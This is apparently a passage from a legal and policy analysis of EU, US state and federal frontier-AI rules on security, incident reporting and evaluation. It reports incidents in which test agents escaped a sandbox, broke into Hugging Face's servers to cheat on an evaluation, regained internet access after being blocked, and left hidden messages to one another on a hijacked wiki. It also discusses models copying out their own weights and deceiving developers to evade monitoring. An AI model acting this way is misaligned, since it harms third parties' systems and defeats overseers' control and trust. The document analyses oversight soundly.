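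Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. In a reply sent the same day under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

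### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who can explain what the data mean. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do so.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager.

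OpenAI attributes the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It told reporters that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has described a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR.

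The researchers reject this account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports their separate explanations:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and had not acted on her request to remove it.
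- Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts could both be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. But an employee who does not know what the policy forbids has a strong reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

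The Illinois law does little to remove this uncertainty. Its whistleblower section protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The listed recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR, or even the auditor whom the developer must hire from 2028.

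## What must be secured, and what must be reported after a breach?

In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model must protect it against theft and tampering. In the three states, a large frontier developer must describe how it protects its model weights and follow that description. Both regimes also require developers to report serious incidents, but define them very differently. If someone copies the weights of a leading model and nobody gets hurt, a signatory of the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office within five days, while the state laws do not appear to require any report.

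### What a thief gains from a copy

A model's weights are files that can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would take up about 800 gigabytes.

Theft of a model is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because many safeguards work only while the developer is running the model. The European Commission's safety chapter lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and access limited to vetted users, among its examples of safeguards. A developer applies both on its own servers, so a thief who runs a copy elsewhere can leave them out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so the copy will refuse them too, but further training can remove this safeguard. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access to the copy, monitor its use or recover it.

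Tampering can do harm even if nobody steals a copy of the model. An insider who alters the weights or plants false examples in the training data could make the model misbehave in situations the insider chooses.

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists the dangers as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft (text from the Future of Life Institute's copy). It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not create duties.

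The state duty is narrower. The text from the Illinois General Assembly, which has the same list of framework topics as California's law, requires the developer to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, so the duty would cover a model that customers can use online but cannot download. The provision does not mention algorithms or training data, so the developer would have no state-law duty to protect a new training method, even a very valuable one.

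Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not have to write a framework, so state law does not require them to describe their security. A start-up could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and keep the weights on a poorly protected server without breaking any of the three laws.

CSIS compared nine state, European and industry frameworks and found security measures in all of them except a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS called the omission surprising, given how valuable model weights are to developers.

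### The security goal

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers security, a signatory first writes a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects given its models' current and future capabilities.

The company then adopts the measures in Appendix 4. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its model report. It can also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. The commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

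A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is freely available. But the Code does not specify how to compare capabilities, and a model can be worse than an open model at programming but better at biology. The best open models keep improving, so a closed model that needs full protection under the Code this year may be exempt next year. Article 55 contains no such exemption, though "adequate" protection for an outdated model could reasonably be light.

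### The measures in Appendix 4

The appendix pairs each objective with a measure to reach it. The general measures, which most well-run companies already use, include multi-factor authentication, email filters against phishing, rules for removable drives and prompt software updates. The company must also use a "zero trust" architecture, in which no device gets access merely because it is on the office network.

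More specialised measures protect the weights. The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy. It restricts access to those devices, with an alert if anyone copies weights to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip. It also limits who can enter its data centres and inspects them for unauthorised people and devices.

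Encryption does not protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them first. The company may therefore decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory. Where appropriate, it must also use confidential computing, in which the processor isolates the data even from other software on the same machine.

Researchers and their software need some access to the weights, and the weights could be stolen through any point of access. The company must authorise each person and program individually, check the list at least every six months, and review the software for flaws. It must also harden these interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Copying 800 gigabytes takes less than two hours at one gigabit per second but more than a week at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

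Insider measures include background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability. The company also trains staff to recognise and report insider threats, and checks its training data for signs of tampering. The appendix also covers the risk that the model itself acts as an insider by copying its own weights out. To reduce that risk, the company runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the model's code can reach.

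The rules on outside security review are weaker than the Code's rules on outside model evaluation. A signatory needs regular independent reviews only if it judges its own expertise inadequate, so a large developer with an experienced security department can probably do without them. It must still, "as appropriate", test its defences with frequent simulated attacks and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also test the integrity of its staff periodically, monitor all its networks and devices for suspicious activity, and have a team that responds to alerts.

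### Security promises under state law

The developer's description of its security is binding, like the rest of its framework. If a company commits in its framework to encrypting every stored copy of its model weights, and an employee leaves one backup unencrypted, the company has violated the framework even if nobody ever finds the backup.

A theft of model weights is not in itself a violation if the company kept its promises. It also doesn't automatically mean that the company violated Article 55, because even adequate protection can fail.

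A detailed public account of a company's defences also helps attackers, so most companies will presumably use their right to redact here more than anywhere else in the framework.

### Does either regime expect defence against states?

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND, sets out a widely used scale of five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company's defences are likely to stop.

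| RAND level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers' agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The Code's minimum Security Goal covers roughly the attackers at RAND's Level 3, though the Code does not adopt RAND's levels or lists of controls. Signatories must describe in the model report how far their measures align with relevant international standards or guidance, and the Code gives the RAND report as an example.

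The Code does not explicitly require defence against states. The minimum names "non-state external threats", which suggests that the drafters left states out on purpose. But a signatory must also include "other expected threat actors", taking its models' capabilities into account. A company whose model can find unknown flaws in major operating systems would struggle to explain why it does not expect foreign intelligence services to want the model. The better reading is that such a company must include states in its Security Goal or give the AI Office a good reason for leaving them out. How much protection it then needs is a matter of judgement.

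State law sets no minimum on this scale. A large frontier developer could comply by publishing a description of Level 2 defences. If it claims to resist attacks by nation-states, that claim becomes enforceable, so its lawyers have a reason to remove it.

There are practical reasons to stop short of Levels 4 and 5. An intelligence service can recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and spend years on one target, and a private company cannot match that alone. Strict isolation also slows research. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the tighter controls it introduced after the Hugging Face breach came "at the cost of research velocity". But the agencies at Levels 4 and 5 are the attackers best able to steal a frontier model and run it at scale, and the public has no assurance under either regime that developers could stop them.

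### Which incidents a developer must report

Article 55(1)(c), in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, depending on the harm. Each state law has one main deadline and a shorter one for emergencies. METR lists the deadlines for California and New York and who receives the reports.

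| Regime | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU, signatory | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | As above | 5 days |
| EU, signatory | A death | As above | 10 days |
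| EU, signatory | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | As above | 15 days |
| EU, not a signatory | A serious incident | As above | "Without undue delay" |
| California | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | A critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
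| Illinois | A critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| All three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

Section 15(c) of the enacted Illinois statute, published by the state's General Assembly, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

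### What "serious" and "critical" mean

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions in the other two states. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
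3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the first item, a foreign agency could steal the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until somebody was injured. The 24-hour rule does not change this, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. By the time an injury makes the theft reportable, officials have lost their best chance to limit the damage.

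The fourth item is the only one that does not require harm. Under it, a developer need not report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The EU definition also starts from harm. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, quotes the opening of Article 3(49), under which an AI system's malfunction, or another event involving the system, is serious if it causes, even indirectly, certain harms to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code names cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not, and expressly includes the theft of model weights, so a signatory has a much clearer duty to report such a theft than a company that has not signed.

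The draft guidance does not cover incidents involving systemic-risk models. In November 2025, the Commission published a separate template for reporting those incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

### When the clock starts, and what the report contains

A signatory's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware that its model was involved, not from the incident. Suppose an AI agent permanently disables a regional power company's control system on a Monday, and the developer learns on Friday that the agent was running on its model. The two-day deadline runs from Friday. A signatory must also look for incidents by following sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and must tell customers how to report problems.

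The EU's initial report is longer than the state ones. It covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and what the company recommends the authorities do. The company notes what information is missing, then updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues. A final report, due within 60 days after the incident ends, adds an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

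An Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. A developer can write that within 72 hours, before it understands what went wrong, and amend it later. The EU report gives officials more information, but a signatory has five days to report stolen weights, and a thief can copy them many times in that time.

The public will rarely see either kind of report. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, though officials can pass them to legislators, the governor and the federal government. From 2029 the state agency must send legislators and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents. The public will also be able to report incidents to the agency.

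### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI breach in the summer of 2026 is a good test of these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models did so to cheat on the evaluation. The models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and entered accounts on several other services. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI has not reported any theft of model weights.

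OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates that matter for reporting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and staff trace it to agents but let the evaluation continue |
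| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then blocks some of the agents' access |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
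| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and makes its involvement public |

### Did OpenAI have to report it in the EU?

The break-in fits the Code's category for reporting within five days, since the Code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if the five-day period began on 20 July, its initial report was due by 25 July.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the incident at all. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which Küsters wrote for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues that it probably does not. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads the reporting duty as applying to models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers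 do their most demanding capability tests before release.

Three points count against this reading.

The European Commission's *Recital 115* says that a provider should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". Development is mostly over by the time a model goes on sale, so the word "development" would have little effect if the duty to report began only then.

Commitment 9 of the Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's opening principles include development before market release in that lifecycle. A signatory has therefore promised to report incidents that occur before release. That promise cannot extend the Act's scope, so if Article 2(8) excludes the case, the AI Office could not fine OpenAI for not reporting it.

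The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI reported that agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public data set. The Act regulates the model as well as the finished product, and the weights appear to have belonged to a model on the market. That would weaken any defence by OpenAI that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the one it sells.

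Küsters is probably right that the text is unclear about the research prototype, but his conclusion is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. He asks the Commission to settle the question through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated reporting mechanism.

By the time of the June alert, the agents had administrator-level access to one of OpenAI's own internal systems, and staff had traced the activity to them. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline for reporting it was 2 July, more than a week before the agents reached Hugging Face. The Code's category is not limited to attacks on outsiders. But the Code does not specify whose awareness inside a company starts the reporting period, and OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how far the agents were communicating with one another.

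### Did OpenAI meet its security duties?

OpenAI used a sandbox, as Appendix 4 requires, and the models escaped through previously unknown flaws. The escape alone does not show that OpenAI's protection was inadequate. Its response to warnings is harder to defend, because the appendix also requires a "timely and effective" response to suspicious activity, and staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

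OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Commitment 6 fits this case imperfectly. It aims to limit the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft of a model, but at Hugging Face the model was the intruder and the target was another company's data. The Code's rules on loss of control and cyber offence fit the danger better, and they depend mainly on the provider's own risk assessment.

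### Did OpenAI have to report it in California?

California's was the only state law in force. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require injury or catastrophic harm, so only the fourth could apply. It also requires that the models count as frontier models. That seems likely given OpenAI's position, but the company has not confirmed it by publishing their training compute.

The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they did so by deception is debatable. They posed as authorised users, which a prosecutor could call deceptive, though OpenAI could reply that they deceived software rather than the company. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to tempt models into escaping. As for increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's capabilities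 make loss of control possible.

If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it in California, counting from 20 July. Under the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027, the deadline would have been 23 July. Even though OpenAI called the event "unprecedented", a lawyer could advise in good faith that the law did not require a report.

The incident is also relevant to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must send to California. A serious assessment by OpenAI after July 2026 would almost have to include the breach.

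### Who was told, and when

OpenAI's July statement and its later updates describe contact with Hugging Face, outside security advisers and affected services. They do not mention a regulator.

Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

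Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI had informed them privately before its public announcement, according to Foo (2026). They said Anthropic had also informed them privately before it announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

The officials were in a position to know, but they also had a reason to defend their office. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI told the Commission in confidence while Parliament and everyone else found out from the blog. According to the officials, OpenAI informed them by 21 July, well within five days of making the connection. But a briefing is not the Code's initial report, which has seven kinds of information. The officials said that more information was coming and that they might follow up "more formally". The Commission did not gain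 the power to fine providers until 2 August.

A second OpenAI case shows how the deadlines can fail even when the company files a report. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers found the posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission later confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it.

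The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. TNW concludes that such a case has no obvious deadline under the Code. The five-day limit might apply if taking over a neglected website is a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Code does not define how serious a breach must be. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly, so whether the report was late could depend on whether the five-day limit applies.

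## What does the US federal government ask of developers?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to document, test or secure frontier models the way the EU and the three states do. General federal laws, such as those against fraud and computer intrusion, still apply to AI companies. Companies that give the government early access to new models, or promise audits and internal controls, do so voluntarily.

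| Arrangement | Documentation | Testing | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | No public document from the developer | Government tests before and after release | No announced requirement |
| June 2026 order and August framework | No public document from the developer | Government access for up to 30 days before release | Reported rules for handling a model during the review |
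| September 2026 accord | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Internal monitoring, internal checks and an outside audit or evaluation | No reported promise about model weights |

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the federal government. It is part of NIST, the standards institute in the Department of Commerce. Under President Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute, and it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 but kept the testing work. In spring 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. On the same day, Microsoft signed a deliberately broader agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

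The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. In November 2024, it published its first results, from joint tests with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The subjects tested overlap with the Code of Practice's risks from biological weapons and cyber offence, but neither report included a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

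In its 2024 announcement, NIST promised the companies feedback on how to make their models safer, but it did not promise a public report on each model or set a minimum time for testing. A developer can therefore release a model that CAISI has tested without either party publishing the results.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had not promised to cooperate. CAISI has no legal power to demand access to closed models, so it depends on their developers to provide it.

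State law may still require a large frontier developer to disclose CAISI's involvement in testing, because the disclosure rule covers third-party evaluators and a federal agency would probably count as one.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) calls the order a "notable departure" for an administration that had revoked Biden's order, and attributes the change to more capable frontier models.

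The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the review window from a proposed 90 days to 30. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both the May draft and the final order rule out an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines. Some officials had compared the planned system to one.

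Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

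- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 May and to everyone else on 15 June, the government could have access from 1 April, 75 days before the public. That is longer than many descriptions of the order suggest, but "up to" sets only a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week.

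The thirty-day window is close to the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A serious test of hacking ability therefore seems feasible within the window if the government has prepared its tests in advance.

The EU and the states use thresholds based on training compute, while the federal order defines a covered model by its performance on a classified benchmark. A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will pass 10^26 operations, but because the benchmark is classified, it has to ask the government whether its model passes. The federal test can cover a model that is unusually good at hacking despite modest training compute. However, the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

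The order does not give the government power to stop a release. It states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, the government could warn the developer and ask for a delay, but it could not use this order to impose one.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture", with classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A later president or Congress could make this process compulsory without having to design a new one. Companies that want government contracts may also find it hard to refuse review, although the order does not make it a condition of any contract.

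Other critics thought the order was too weak. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who welcomed Trump's acknowledgement of the threat but wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group The Alliance for Secure AI, said upcoming models would be more dangerous than Mythos and that companies could not be trusted to act voluntarily.

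Most of the order's remaining provisions concern defence against hackers rather than duties for developers. They include a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This provision could help punish someone who stole a model by hacking, but it does not require the developer to protect the model against theft.

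### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, so the White House could release it without declassifying anything.

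OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies there agreed to it. What outsiders know comes mainly from people familiar with the process. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes these reported terms:

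- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition.
- Developers submit a model that is as close as possible to ready for launch, rather than an early version.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of access, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

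The last term would be the only federal rule that covers both a model's security and its internal use. State law lets a developer keep using an unreleased model in-house as long as the developer follows its own framework. A federal limit on employees' access would go further, but only for about a month. By the time a model is nearly ready for launch, the developer may already have used it for half a year to write code and train its successor.

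Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework. This would leave out the Chinese models that worry US officials most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer for a review by American intelligence officials, and the government can already download those models. The omission matters more to American developers of open models, some of whom fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

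Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the White House's AI framework. Its 28 signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed the text while writing its own rules.

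Keeping the test questions secret is easy to justify, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on purpose, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because the government could disclose how long a review lasts, which agencies take part and what happens when they find a serious danger without revealing the test questions. The EU publishes this kind of procedural detail in its Code of Practice and keeps the individual model reports confidential.

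The coalition also wrote that the government would hold "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The June order gives it no such legal power. The concern is more plausible as a prediction of how companies would behave, since few would release a model the week after the NSA had privately advised against it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, went further and called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Without the text, outsiders can't tell how close the process comes to licensing.

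### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the accord's term for AI, and on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people.

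The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
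2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording on hacking follows the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems during tests.

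The structure resembles the division of responsibility in Commitment 8 of the Code. The third layer goes further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the outside auditor checks whether the controls work, not just whether the company has followed its own rules.

Illinois is much stricter about when the audit happens, how independent the auditor is and what the public can read. The reported terms of the accord do not cover these points, so a company could presumably satisfy the third layer with one confidential evaluation by a firm of its choice.

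Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the Code, which requires outside evaluators, among other things. The accord also calls for outside assessment, but it covers the subject in one sentence, while the Code has an appendix on it, and Meta decides how to carry out the assessment. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the accord's six signatories.

The accord states no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them regardless. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting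 responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

State law could give some of these promises legal force. If a large frontier developer copied the four layers into its Californian safety framework, California law would require it to follow them. A company that falsely claimed publicly that an outside auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk could also break the state's ban on misleading statements. A signatory that did neither of these things but broke its promises would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

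### The effort to override state law

The administration has asked companies for voluntary commitments while trying to remove the binding duties that states impose. Congress can preempt state law, meaning displace it with federal law, by passing a statute within its constitutional powers. A president normally cannot do this alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies and does not repeal state laws.

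Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed to limit state AI laws indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of varying state laws.

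The advisers' recommendations, released in March 2026, call for Congress to preempt state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The recommendations have no legal effect of their own.

The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). That law concerns unfair treatment by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have challenged the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois in court.

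A challenge to the state frontier laws based on interstate commerce would face a difficult precedent. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state can thus regulate what companies sell within its borders even when this affects businesses elsewhere. Courts usually strike down state laws on interstate commerce grounds for favoring local businesses, but the frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike. Developers might do better to argue that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech.

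### What the federal bills would change

The most detailed proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released with four colleagues on 4 June 2026. Its frontier provisions follow the state laws closely. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page text uses the same revenue threshold and catastrophic-risk figures as those laws.

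In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators had published no text, so the bill's terms are less certain than those of the House draft.

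| | House draft (June) | Senate talks (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A public framework from each large frontier developer | No reported requirement |
| Testing | The framework covers whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the thresholds used to decide | Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test models; the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests |
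| Protection against theft | The framework covers the security of nonpublic model weights | No reported requirement |
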